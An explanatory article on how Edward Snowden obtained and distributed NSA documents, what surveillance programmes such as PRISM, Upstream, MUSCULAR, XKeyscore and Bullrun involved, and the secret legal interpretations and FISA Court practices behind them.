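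Snowden started at Booz Allen at the end of March 2013, as an infrastructure analyst in an NSA centre that helped defend military networks from foreign hackers. By then he had contacted Greenwald and Poitras. On 31 March he sent Poitras a link to an encrypted file, but not the key, according to the website Libroot's *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026).

Snowden's job title explains how he obtained some of the documents, but not all of them. When the title became news that summer, Dark Reading argued that it explained how a supposed administrator had obtained such sensitive material. Snowden told a Hong Kong newspaper that he took the job to see lists of the machines the NSA had hacked around the world. The job also let him search intercepted communications for the first time, but he had this access for only about six weeks. His supervisor wrote that the team was not allowed to use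 data from PRISM, the programme that collects targeted accounts' communications from American internet companies, and that Snowden twice asked how to get it.

The committee found that many of the documents Snowden removed were ones he could open only after he started his new job. But his new desk did not have the kind of computer he had been using to extract files, so after hours he drove twenty minutes back to his old building, where he had no other reason to be, and used the computer at his old desk.

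Snowden took intercepted communications as well as documents about the NSA's programmes, although Anderson and the supervisor both said he took only the documents. In July 2014 The Washington Post reported on about 22,000 collection reports that Snowden had given to Gellman. They contained roughly 160,000 emails and instant messages that the NSA had intercepted through PRISM and from internet cables. The supervisor guessed that the NSA might not have cancelled all of Snowden's administrator rights when he left Dell on a Friday and joined Booz Allen the following Monday, which could explain how he got the messages.

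### What the administrator's rights added

On 17 June 2013 Anderson briefed officials at the White House, who asked whether there was another Snowden. He said he didn't know. He later said that Snowden's TS/SCI clearance had given him access to "the lion's share" of the material. Snowden's administrator rights had given him access to only a small part of it, but they had also let him take data off the network, which Anderson said an ordinary user could not have done.

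On Anderson's account, thousands of people could have read the documents, but far fewer could have removed them. His remarks therefore don't support the conclusion of Shane Harris, the journalist who reported them, that any of the thousands of people at the NSA with the same clearance could have done what Snowden did. Removing files may have been easier than Anderson suggested, since NPR reported that some NSA computers still had ports for memory sticks in June 2013. Even so, Snowden's ability to remove files came largely from his work as an administrator, rather than from the read access he mostly shared with other cleared staff.

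The same work helped him go unnoticed. Clapper told senators that Snowden had been "pretty skilled at staying below the radar". Anderson disagreed. He said that Snowden "was not a ghost" and that people saw him moving documents, but that this was his job. The evidence favours Anderson. The committee found that Snowden's large transfers set off no alerts because he was supposed to move large amounts of data between servers.

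The NSA closely monitored some of Snowden's later work. At Booz Allen, two auditors checked his searches of intercepted communications. But his supervisor wrote that they would not have seen him copying slides and reports, because those were outside the system they audited.

Snowden needed special rights for only a small part of the material, but that part included some of the most personal files. He searched colleagues' drives, including those of people involved in filling a job he had applied for. The committee said he looked on those people's drives for files about hiring and promotion.

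### The dispute over colleagues' passwords

In November 2013 Reuters reported that Snowden might have persuaded as many as 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords. He denied it in January 2014. On 10 February Ethan Bauman, the NSA's legislative director, sent Congress a memo describing a single case.

A civilian employee told the FBI in June 2013 that he had let Snowden use his digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card, to reach classified information on NSAnet. The agency had previously refused Snowden this access. Bauman wrote that Snowden captured the employee's password as he typed it, without his knowledge, and could then reach even more classified information. The NSA revoked the employee's clearance in November, and he resigned in January. A military employee and a contractor also lost their access, but Bauman did not explain what they had done.

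In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee wrote that Snowden had asked several colleagues for their credentials. The committee relied on a July 2013 NSA briefing and on Bauman's memo, so its account also comes from the NSA and is not independent confirmation.

The evidence about the civilian employee is fairly strong, since he admitted a serious breach to the FBI and lost his career over it. There is little public evidence for a larger group. Snowden's denial that he "never stole any passwords" is consistent with borrowing one certificate but not with capturing a password. He made it before Bauman's memo and did not address the accusation in his memoir. Bauman did not say how much Snowden obtained this way, but it was a small share if Anderson was right about the clearance.

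### How many documents?

The published counts run from about 50,000 to 1.8 million, mainly because they count different things.

| Count | What it refers to | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 1.8 million | Documents Snowden "absconded with" | Mike McConnell, vice-chairman of Booz Allen |
| About 1.5 million | Documents removed from NSAnet and JWICS, leaving out 374,000 blank files | House Intelligence Committee |
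| 50,000 to 200,000 | Documents shared with reporters | General Keith Alexander, director of the NSA |
| About 58,000 | Documents held by The Guardian | Alan Rusbridger, the paper's editor |
| About 50,000 | Pandora, an encrypted archive for Poitras and Gellman | *What happened to the Snowden archive* |
| "Hundreds of thousands" | The whole archive | Glenn Greenwald, in 2023 |

The largest counts of documents probably include every file that Snowden's software touched. An indexing program opens every file it finds on a server, whether or not anyone later copies it. The emptywheel blog post *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) quotes Charlie Savage of The New York Times, who wrote that investigators had established only that Snowden "touched" about 1.5 million files, essentially those that his search program had indexed.

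Alexander said much the same soon after he retired in 2014. He told an Australian newspaper that the NSA could count what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, but "we don't have an accurate way of counting" what he took. Greenwald cited the admission in The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014) and called the figure of 1.7 million a fabrication. The figure looks more like a real count of what Snowden touched, wrongly described as what he took.

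The House committee wrote that Snowden had removed 1.5 million documents. But Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take?* reported that by 2014, intelligence officials believed he had been unable to take many of the files he looked at. The officials who assessed the damage sorted the files by how likely they were to have got out. The first group was documents the press had already used, and the second was documents Snowden would probably have collected along with those.

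Snowden says he took far fewer than 1.7 million documents. According to Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014), he told *Wired* that he had left traces to help investigators distinguish the files he copied from those he only accessed, and that the NSA missed these traces.

Snowden also handed over fewer files than he collected. By his account, he used the old Dell computer to discard documents that were irrelevant or contained legitimate secrets. He once said that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed, which is hard to believe. Even if he gave journalists only 50,000, he would have had to read about 165 a day from July 2012 to May 2013. When the comedian John Oliver pressed him on this in 2015, he said only that he understood what he had turned over.

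Not every journalist received the same files. Snowden sent Poitras and Gellman the keys to Pandora on 21 May 2013. In Hong Kong he gave MacAskill a separate set from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and MacAskill took it to The Guardian's London office. The sets may overlap, so adding their counts would not give a reliable total. *Snowden leaked 200,000 NSA documents*, published by iTnews, reports Alexander's estimate of 50,000 to 200,000, which is broad enough to cover both sets. Greenwald has held a full copy since 2013, so his higher figure deserves some weight, but he gave no exact count, and the number of documents Snowden carried out of the building remains unknown.

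### What happened to the archive

Snowden could have put everything online himself, but he wanted journalists to check the facts, supply the context and decide what was newsworthy. Gellman told Michigan Public (2020) that Snowden "absolutely did not want us to dump the entire archive online".

He also wanted several people to hold copies, in case one was lost. On 10 May 2013 he posted a box from Kunia to a journalist in Brooklyn, who passed it on, unopened, for delivery to Poitras. The name on the return address was "B Manning", and the street number was one digit away from Snowden's own, according to The Intercept's *The Strangers Who Got Snowden's Secrets in the Mail* (2017). Later that month, at his urging, Poitras gave copies to three more people. One was Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, and the other two have never been named publicly. Snowden says he took no copy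 to Russia.

The Guardian kept its London copy of the documents for less than two months. On 20 July 2013, under pressure from the British government, three of the paper's executives destroyed the computers that held it while two GCHQ technicians supervised. The New York Times and the investigative newsroom ProPublica had their own copies from The Guardian, and Der Spiegel had one from Poitras.

The press published very little of this material. In December 2013, Rusbridger told a parliamentary committee that the Guardian had published "I think 26 documents" of the 58,000 or more it had seen, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Guardian editor tells Parliament Snowden data is secure* (2013). The House committee found that by August 2016 news organisations everywhere had published or cited less than 0.1 percent of the 1.5 million documents it counted, or fewer than 1,500. If the archive held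 50,000 documents, that would be less than 3 percent of it.

*What happened to the Snowden archive* reports that The Guardian stopped publishing Snowden documents in February 2014. Der Spiegel stopped in January 2015, and The New York Times and ProPublica published their last documents that summer. The Intercept, which Greenwald and Poitras had helped to found, continued almost alone until it closed its archive in March 2019. Defenders of the closure argued that the remaining documents had aged and that other outlets had already stopped publishing them. The Intercept released one more batch on 29 May 2019, including material on how the NSA spied on satellite internet systems in the Middle East.

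No news organisation has published a document from the archive since. Greenwald said in 2019 that he and Poitras each still had a full copy, and Poitras said in 2022 that there was "still more to report". Neither has explained why they have published nothing more from it.

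## What surveillance did the Snowden documents reveal?

The Snowden documents described surveillance under different legal rules. The NSA needed approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court) for most of its collection inside the United States. That court meets mostly in secret and usually hears only the government. Abroad, the NSA relied mainly on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. No court supervises collection under that order, and the collection picks up many Americans' messages along with those of foreigners. Other documents described ordinary espionage against foreign governments and armed groups.

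In mid-2013 the main programmes worked under these rules:

| Programme | Whose data | Authority | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records | Callers in the United States, suspected or not | Section 215 of the Patriot Act | Five years, but none for search results |
| PRISM | Targeted foreigners abroad and the people they write to | Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Five years after the court's yearly approval expires |
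| Upstream | Targeted foreigners abroad whose traffic crosses American cables, and people who mention their addresses | Section 702 | Two years after that approval expires for internet traffic, five for phone calls |
| Tempora | Anyone whose traffic crosses a cable tapped in Britain | British ministers' warrants | Three days for content, 30 for metadata |
| MUSCULAR | Google and Yahoo users | Executive Order 12333 for the NSA | Three to five days in a buffer, normally up to five years for what the NSA selects |
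| XKeyscore | People whose data other programmes collected | Whatever covers the original collection | Usually three to five days for content, 30 for metadata |
| Bullrun | Users of encryption the NSA could break or weaken | The NSA's general powers, sometimes with court orders to companies | No fixed limit while the NSA is still decrypting |

### Americans' phone records

The Guardian's first article revealed a FISA Court order that required part of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its call records every day. Other companies had similar orders. The fullest public description of the programme is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism measures, had access to classified court opinions, and the NSA showed it how the system worked.

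Each record held the two phone numbers, the date, time and length of the call, and some details of its route through the network. This is metadata, or data about a communication rather than its content. The records contained no names, though the government could find them in a directory or with a subpoena. At the NSA's request, the companies removed the location of mobile phone towers before sending the records. The great majority of the calls began and ended inside the United States.

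This was bulk collection, in which the NSA gathered customers' records first and decided later whose to examine. The government reapplied to the court about every ninety days, and the companies could not tell their customers about it. Officials told The Washington Post in February 2014 that the NSA was getting less than 30 percent of the country's call records because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones, and that it wanted to close that gap.

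Analysts could search the main database only by starting from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to approve the seed, finding that stated facts gave reasonable suspicion of a link to a listed terrorist organisation. The software then showed the numbers in contact with the seed, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. It blocked searches from unapproved numbers and any attempt to go beyond three steps. In 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 seeds.

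### How far three steps reach

Analysts call this method contact chaining. Suppose that every person has 40 contacts and that no two people share any. Starting from one person, the first step reaches 40 people, the second adds 1,600 and the third adds 64,000, for a total of about 65,600. President Obama cut the limit from three steps to two in January 2014, which reduces the total in this example to about 1,600.

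The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board used 75 contacts instead, which gives 5,625 numbers at the second step and more than 420,000 at the third. Both examples are simplified. A person's friends often know each other, so later steps often include numbers already on the list. But a voicemail service or a busy takeaway can link thousands of strangers. NSA technicians could remove such "high volume" numbers before analysts searched.

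From late 2012 the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically. Its computers followed the chain of contacts from every approved seed for three steps and copied the results to a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search this database for any number if they had a valid foreign intelligence purpose, even if they did not suspect its user of terrorism. They could also combine the records with other data. The court did not require a log of these searches, and the five-year limit did not apply.

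The board calculated that 300 seeds would put more than 120 million numbers in the store. It multiplied the 420,000 numbers in its example by 300, which assumes that no two seeds lead to the same person, so the real number was probably much lower. Still, nearly all the people in the store would have been there because of someone else's calls. From May 2006 to May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies only about 2,900 numbers as leads from the programme, in 277 reports. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

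### PRISM

PRISM collects the content of communications from chosen accounts. It operates under Section 702, a 2008 law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes how PRISM works.

Suppose an NSA analyst learns that a foreigner abroad uses an email address at an American company to discuss a terrorist plot. The analyst checks more than one source for the person's location and nationality, and names the foreign power or territory that the intelligence concerns. Two senior analysts review the request. The FBI then sends the address to the company, which has already received a written order to cooperate. The company hands over messages to and from that address until the NSA tells it to stop. The NSA calls an email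 address or phone number used this way a selector, and does not allow a person's name or a word such as "bomb" to be one.

Government computers check that the company has sent only what the FBI asked for, then label the messages with the law that allowed their collection. Analysts with the right training can search them. The NSA receives all the messages, and the CIA and FBI can get copies of some of them.

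Once a year, the FISA Court reviews a certification that sets out the kinds of intelligence the government wants, along with the rules for choosing targets and protecting Americans' information. The court does not approve the individual targets. The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013.

The Washington Post reported that analysts needed only 51 percent confidence that a target was foreign. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the rule was stricter, because analysts had to resolve any conflicting evidence before choosing a target. The Justice Department reviewed a year of targeting decisions and found that in 0.4 percent of them, the account's user was American or in the United States. That figure includes only the mistakes the NSA later noticed.

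More often, the NSA obtains an American's messages because the American wrote to a target. The Post found that nine in ten account holders in the intercepted messages Snowden gave Gellman were not targets. Nearly half the files contained details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans.

Agencies could also search the stored messages for a particular American's communications. In 2013 the NSA approved 198 identifiers belonging to Americans, such as email addresses, for searches of content, and the CIA ran about 1,900 such searches. The FBI did not count its searches, but its staff searched the data whenever they opened a national security investigation, and sometimes in ordinary criminal cases.

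### The "direct access" error

The first news reports described PRISM differently. On 6 June 2013 The Guardian reported that the NSA had "direct access" to the systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and others, in a story that Common Dreams reprinted as *NSA Taps in to Systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and others* (2013). The Washington Post wrote that the NSA and FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers" of nine companies. An NSA slide did contain the phrase "Collection directly from the servers of these U.S. Service Providers".

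The companies quickly denied it. The revised Post article in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post* (2014) includes their statements. Apple said it had never heard of PRISM. Facebook, Google and Yahoo said they did not give the government direct access to their servers, and Microsoft said it obeyed only orders about specific accounts or identifiers.

On 8 June The Guardian responded by publishing the slide, as *The NSA's Prism & its Capabilities* (2013) noted. The slide listed PRISM next to collection from fibre-optic cables, with advice to analysts to use both. In that context, "directly from the servers" probably meant from the companies rather than from cables.

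The Post had already changed its article. The original opening, which Bennett's *More NSA and FBI Collection* (2013) quoted on the day it appeared, described a system that could "track a person's movements and contacts over time". The revised version replaced this with "track foreign targets" and cited another classified report, which described NSA staff sending instructions to equipment at sites the companies controlled. The Post also dropped its claim that the companies took part knowingly, according to The Next Web's *WaPost backtracks on claim tech companies 'participate knowingly' in PRISM data collection* (2013).

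Clapper's office issued its own description of PRISM on 8 June, which is reproduced in Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013). The office called PRISM an internal government computer system and said that the government "does not unilaterally obtain information from the servers" of American companies. Companies supplied the data knowingly, in response to written orders. The oversight board gave a consistent account, based on classified briefings.

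The Post had therefore withdrawn its largely correct claim that the companies knew, and kept its incorrect claim about their central servers. The companies' denials were narrow but probably true. Apple could easily have obeyed Section 702 orders for months without hearing the NSA's code name for the system.

### Upstream collection

Section 702 also lets the NSA collect phone calls and internet traffic from the cables that link networks, with help from the American companies that run them. This is useful when a target's email provider is foreign and doesn't have to obey an American order. The equipment is designed to filter out traffic with both ends in the United States, then keep whatever contains a selector. In 2011 this brought in about 26.5 million internet transactions a year. PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications the NSA acquired under Section 702.

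Unlike PRISM, Upstream also collected messages "about" a target. The NSA could collect a message between two people who were not targets if it contained a target's email address. A mention of the target's name was not enough. The NSA ended "about" collection in 2017.

The equipment also could not reliably separate messages that travelled together, such as when a web page loads many emails at once. If one of them contained a selector, the NSA took them all. The FISA Court misunderstood this for more than two years, until the government corrected its description in May 2011. The court then estimated that upstream collection might be taking in tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. In October Judge John Bates found that the rules for handling this material violated the law and the Constitution. The NSA isolated the riskiest transactions, shortened the retention limit to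 two years and deleted what it had collected under the old rules.

### Tempora and the taps on Google and Yahoo

Britain's GCHQ collected from cables on a larger scale through its Tempora programme, which the Guardian revealed on 21 June 2013. GCHQ had attached probes to fibre-optic cables where they reached Britain, with help from the companies that ran the cables. Its computers discarded bulky traffic such as film downloads and held the rest for a few days while they searched it for about 40,000 selectors chosen by GCHQ and 31,000 chosen by the NSA.

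Ministers authorised this under a law from 2000 that covered "external" communications, those with at least one end abroad. In 2014 a senior British official confirmed that a Briton's Google search or Facebook post could count as external because the company's servers were abroad. The Guardian reported that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables and could process data from at least 46 at a time. Parliament's intelligence committee said in 2015 that GCHQ's systems covered only a very small percentage of the links that make up the internet. Both could be true because the internet has so many links.

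The NSA and GCHQ also ran MUSCULAR together. In 2013, Google and Yahoo kept copies of users' data in several countries and constantly transferred it between their data centres over private, mostly unencrypted cables. MUSCULAR copied this traffic outside the United States. According to the Post's article in the Pulitzer Prizes collection, the data first went into GCHQ's buffer. NSA software then decoded the companies' special formats and kept what passed its filters. Yahoo sometimes moved a user's whole email archive at once, so a tap could capture years of messages. The NSA received about 181 million records in the 30 days to 9 January 2013.

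Google and Yahoo said they had not given the government access to their data centres, and Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged". Alexander, the NSA's director, said the agency had no access to the companies' servers. That was probably accurate, but the report concerned the cables between the data centres. MUSCULAR was much closer than PRISM to what people had feared in June, because the NSA took data without asking the companies.

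Other programmes under Executive Order 12333 collected more than 250 million email address books a year and nearly five billion records a day on the locations of mobile phones. The NSA compared the phones' movements to find unknown companions of known targets. It did not aim these programmes at Americans, but two senior officials did not dispute that it collected the address books of millions of them. One official said that when data came from the overseas system, "the assumption is you're not a U.S. person".

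### XKeyscore

NSA analysts searched much of this material with a tool called XKeyscore. In July 2013, The Guardian published a batch of training documents about the tool, which Satter (2013), in *Leaked docs give new insight into NSA's searches*, called an "over-the-shoulder" look at analysts' work. In 2008, XKeyscore ran on more than 700 servers at about 150 sites around the world. An analyst filled in a form with an email address, a range of dates and a reason for the search. The servers then searched their own stored traffic and returned any matches.

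An analyst could also search without knowing an address. One example in the training slides was a search for a German speaker in Pakistan. This made XKeyscore useful for finding new targets, whereas PRISM needed an account to start from. According to The Register (2013), XKeyscore collected at least 41 billion records in one month of 2012, and some sites received so much data that they could keep it for only 24 hours. Analysts could save important items for up to five years in another database, Pinwale.

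In June 2013, Snowden said that he could wiretap anyone from his desk if he had their personal email address. Mike Rogers, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said Snowden was lying. The Guardian's *XKeyscore* article reported that XKeyscore gave analysts the technical ability, but not necessarily the legal right, to search for an American's communications without a warrant. It could find only traffic that the NSA or its partners had already intercepted, so "anyone" was an exaggeration.

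The NSA replied that it limited access to XKeyscore and audited searches. But an audit comes after the search, so an analyst who misused XKeyscore could see the messages before anyone objected. The software for the phone records, in contrast, blocked forbidden searches before they began.

### Bullrun and the Dual_EC generator

Much of what the NSA intercepted was encrypted. In September 2013 The Guardian, The New York Times and ProPublica reported on Bullrun, the agency's programme for defeating encryption. NSA staff stole keys, broke weak systems and worked with companies. One related project cost about $250 million a year. Its aims included putting weaknesses into commercial products and influencing technical standards. Such weaknesses affect everyone who uses the products, including Americans. Section 702 rules limited how long the NSA could keep communications, but made an exception for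 messages it was still decrypting.

The best-known suspected example is Dual_EC, a method of producing random numbers that the US standards agency, NIST, approved in 2006. Encryption programs need random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s, which changes at every round:

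1. The program multiplies s by Q, which gives a new point on the curve. It outputs that point's first coordinate, without the first 16 bits.
2. It multiplies s by P, and the first coordinate of the result becomes the next value of s.

This is secure only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But whoever chose them could have picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. They could then take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next value of s and so every later output.

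The NSA supplied P and Q. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that the points could hide such a trapdoor, but they did not say anyone had built one. In 2013, The New York Times reported that NSA memos from Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had designed the weakness. The Times did not publish the memos, and nobody has revealed d, so the evidence is strong but incomplete.

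NIST advised against using Dual_EC that September and dropped it from its draft guidance in 2014. Most software had never used it, partly because it was slow. But Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had received $10 million from the NSA under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in an RSA product. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. A trapdoor can also help other spies. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another.

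### Espionage against foreign targets

Many of the published documents described foreign intelligence work that had little to do with Americans' privacy. Examples include British spying on delegates to the 2009 G20 summit in London and the NSA's hacking of the Chinese company Huawei. One NSA file described how the agency helped the CIA find Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative in Pakistan. An email from his wife about her living conditions contained enough detail to locate their home, and a drone strike killed him in October 2012. The Washington Post withheld many details of such missions at the request of intelligence officials.

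Snowden's critics rest much of their case on these documents. Congress funds the NSA to find people like Ghul, and American law does not protect foreigners abroad from its surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee wrote in 2016 that the vast majority of the files Snowden took had nothing to do with programmes affecting individual privacy. In June 2013 Snowden said he had not revealed operations against legitimate military targets, only the hacking of civilian institutions such as universities, hospitals and businesses. His statement does not cover the Ghul file, which journalists published later from the archive he gave them.

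The critics' argument is strong for Ghul and Huawei but much weaker for MUSCULAR and the address books. The NSA also classed those programmes as foreign intelligence, and they collected data abroad, but they took large amounts of Americans' data, often from American companies.

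## Why was the law behind the surveillance secret?

In 2006 the FISA Court accepted an interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act that let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The statute was public, but the government classified the interpretation along with the programme. Critics call this secret law, a binding legal interpretation that the public cannot read and so cannot contest. Officials replied that they could not publish the interpretation without revealing the programme.

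### How the FISA Court works

Congress created the court in 1978, after a Senate investigation found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal trial courts, for terms of up to seven years. They take turns spending a week on duty in Washington.

Most of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's work resembles approving a search warrant. The government names a target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power, such as a government or terrorist group, or an agent of one. According to the court's website, the government submits a draft at least seven days in advance, a lawyer on the court's staff looks for weaknesses in it, and the judge indicates whether to approve, change or refuse it. The judge normally hears only from the government, as with an ordinary wiretap application.

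Critics have called the court a rubber stamp because it refused only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Those figures leave out drafts that the government changed or dropped after a judge objected. In 2025, according to the Justice Department (2026), the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. But the judges changed or rejected nearly 39 percent of the 257 drafts for surveillance or physical searches, modifying 82, denying 15 in part and refusing three.

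The charge that the court was a rubber stamp is therefore weak for orders against individual targets. It is stronger for the bulk programmes, which the court began approving in 2004. These programmes raised new legal questions, and the judges settled them after hearing only the government's side. Companies may contest the orders they receive. Yahoo did so in 2007 and lost, and an unnamed company persuaded the court to modify a Section 702 order after a challenge in 2022. But as of August 2013, no phone company had challenged an order for bulk call records.

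The FISA court published almost none of its opinions before Snowden's disclosures. In 2010 the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a process to declassify the court's important legal rulings. The process produced nothing, according to *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). "We tried," a senior intelligence official said in FAS's *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify*, but no meaningful text was left once censors had removed the secrets, the official explained.

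The Justice Department and the FISA Court each referred people who asked for the court's opinions to the other. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued to obtain Judge Bates's 2011 ruling against part of the NSA's cable collection, the Justice Department told it to ask the court. But in 2007 the court had told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to ask the Justice Department, as Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013) reported. The court ruled in June 2013 that its own rules did not prevent release, and the government published the opinion that August.

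The published version has many redactions but is easy to follow. Snowden's documents had already made some of the details public, so the censors had less to remove. Even so, it is very likely that at least one of the court's major rulings could have been redacted and published before 2013 and still been understandable.

### How every phone record became "relevant"

Section 215 let the FBI ask the court for business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation" of terrorism or spying. Congress added the word "relevant" in March 2006. In May the court approved the first bulk order for phone records, without an opinion explaining why the records met that test. By the summer of 2013, 14 judges had approved the programme 34 times. Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full explanation that August, after the leak, and the Obama administration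 published its own legal argument the same month.

The argument began with how broadly to read the word "relevant". In a lawsuit or grand jury investigation, a party can demand documents that might lead to evidence, and courts sometimes allow a demand for a large set of files to find a few useful ones. Opponents accepted this but pointed out that those demands were limited to a particular company, group of people or period, whereas the NSA was receiving records from across the country every day with no end date. The federal appeals court in New York later found no precedent on anything like that scale.

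The government's main argument was that the whole collection was relevant because the NSA needed all of it to search effectively. Terrorists use phones, and the NSA cannot know in advance which numbers they will use. When it discovers a suspicious number, it wants to trace that number's contacts over several years, which it can do only if it already holds everyone's records. Eagan accepted this argument.

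On this reasoning, however, records become relevant because of what the agency's software can do with them, so any large collection might qualify. The government replied that phone records were unusual because they link people to one another, unlike medical or library records. But bank transfers and emails link people too, and newspapers reported in November 2013 that the CIA was using Section 215 to collect international money transfers in bulk. In Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the theory "not a plausible interpretation of the law."

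Section 215 also required the records to be connected to "an authorized investigation". In its applications, the government listed FBI investigations of several terrorist groups and said that all the records were relevant to all of them. When the NSA received the record of a particular call, nobody could say which investigation it concerned. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that the government had in effect treated the records as relevant to counterterrorism in general. The board added that Section 215 allowed only the FBI to receive records, but these went to the NSA.

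The limits on searching, above all the reasonable-suspicion test, reassured the judges. One objection is that Section 215 restricts what the government may obtain in the first place. Another is that the limits failed. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records every day against an alert list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the test. The court had been relying on inaccurate descriptions for almost three years. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". No lawyer had argued against the government, and the judges had depended on the NSA to report its own mistakes.

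The government also argued that Congress had accepted the court's reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. It had prepared classified briefing papers for members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share the 2011 paper with the rest of the House, and voters knew nothing about it.

On the constitutional question, Eagan relied on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled, because he had already given them to the phone company. She reasoned that collecting many people's records did not give any one of them a stronger claim. Judge Richard Leon, of the federal trial court in Washington, disagreed in December 2013. He thought a ruling about a few days of one suspect's calls had little bearing on a five-year database of nearly everyone's.

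Judge William Pauley in New York accepted the government's reading that same month after hearing both sides, and two of the oversight board's five members thought it reasonable. But the word "relevant" excluded very little under that reading, and the judges who first adopted that reading had heard no one make this objection.

### Clapper's answer to Senator Wyden

Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the programme but could not describe it in public. In May 2011 he told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. That September, in a letter reprinted by PolitiFact, he and Senator Mark Udall warned the attorney general that the public was being misled about the legal authority for domestic surveillance.

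On 12 March 2013 Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, testified at an open hearing of the committee. Wyden recalled that the NSA's General Alexander had called stories about the agency keeping dossiers on millions of Americans completely false. He then asked Clapper to answer yes or no whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper said. Wyden asked, "It does not?" Clapper replied, "Not wittingly," and added that the agency might collect some inadvertently.

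Wyden said in June 2013 that he had sent the question to Clapper's office a day early and offered it a chance to amend the answer afterwards. Robert Litt, the office's chief lawyer, later confirmed that the office had received the question but said Clapper had not had a chance to review it.

Clapper gave several explanations once The Guardian had published the Verizon order:

- On 6 June he told *National Journal* he had meant that the NSA does not "voyeuristically pore through" Americans' emails.
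- In an NBC interview broadcast on 9 June, he compared the question to asking a man when he would stop beating his wife, and said he had answered in the "least untruthful manner". He also said that to him "collecting" data meant taking a book off the library shelf and reading it, not just storing it.
- In a letter to the committee's chairwoman dated 21 June, he called his answer "clearly erroneous" and apologised. He wrote that the word "dossiers" had made him think of the content of messages, and that he "simply didn't think of" Section 215.

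The NBC interview and the letter are hard to reconcile, because Clapper could not have chosen the "least untruthful" answer about a programme he had forgotten. Some evidence supports the letter, since "not wittingly" would be a sensible answer about the Americans' messages that the NSA picks up under Section 702. But Wyden had asked about any type of data, and his office had given notice of the question. Clapper's thinking remains uncertain, but it is clearer that his staff soon knew the answer was wrong. Litt wrote in 2014 that he had told one of Wyden's aides so within days, but that the office could not correct it publicly because the programme was classified.

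Clapper's defenders make a similar argument about his answer to Wyden. The truthful answer was yes, and saying so in public would have disclosed a classified programme. Asking to reply in private would have been a strong hint, since an official with nothing to hide could say no. Wyden and the rest of the committee already knew the answer, so the defenders say that Wyden was setting a trap and that nobody on the committee was deceived.

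This explains why Clapper could not say yes, but not why he said no instead of declining to answer, as officials often do when asked about intelligence in open hearings. A refusal would have hinted at less than Wyden already had over the previous two years. The public and many members of Congress were deceived, even if the committee was not. The defence also fits badly with Clapper's own letter, because he could not have been protecting a programme he had forgotten. It better explains why he did not publicly correct his answer for three months.

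In December 2013 seven House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate Clapper for lying to Congress. The department never charged him. Prosecutors would have had to prove that he knew his answer was false, and he had offered an innocent explanation in his letter. The five-year time limit for charges expired in March 2018.

### From guessing to suing

Secrecy protected surveillance from challenges in ordinary courts. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, saying the NSA was probably intercepting their calls to clients and sources abroad. On 26 February 2013, two weeks before Clapper testified, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they had no standing, meaning the right to bring a case, because they could only speculate that the government had collected their communications. They could not get proof because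 the list of targets was secret.

The government had assured the justices that someone would be able to challenge the law, because prosecutors would tell defendants when evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. It emerged later in 2013 that prosecutors had not been doing this. The Justice Department changed its practice and gave the first such notice that October.

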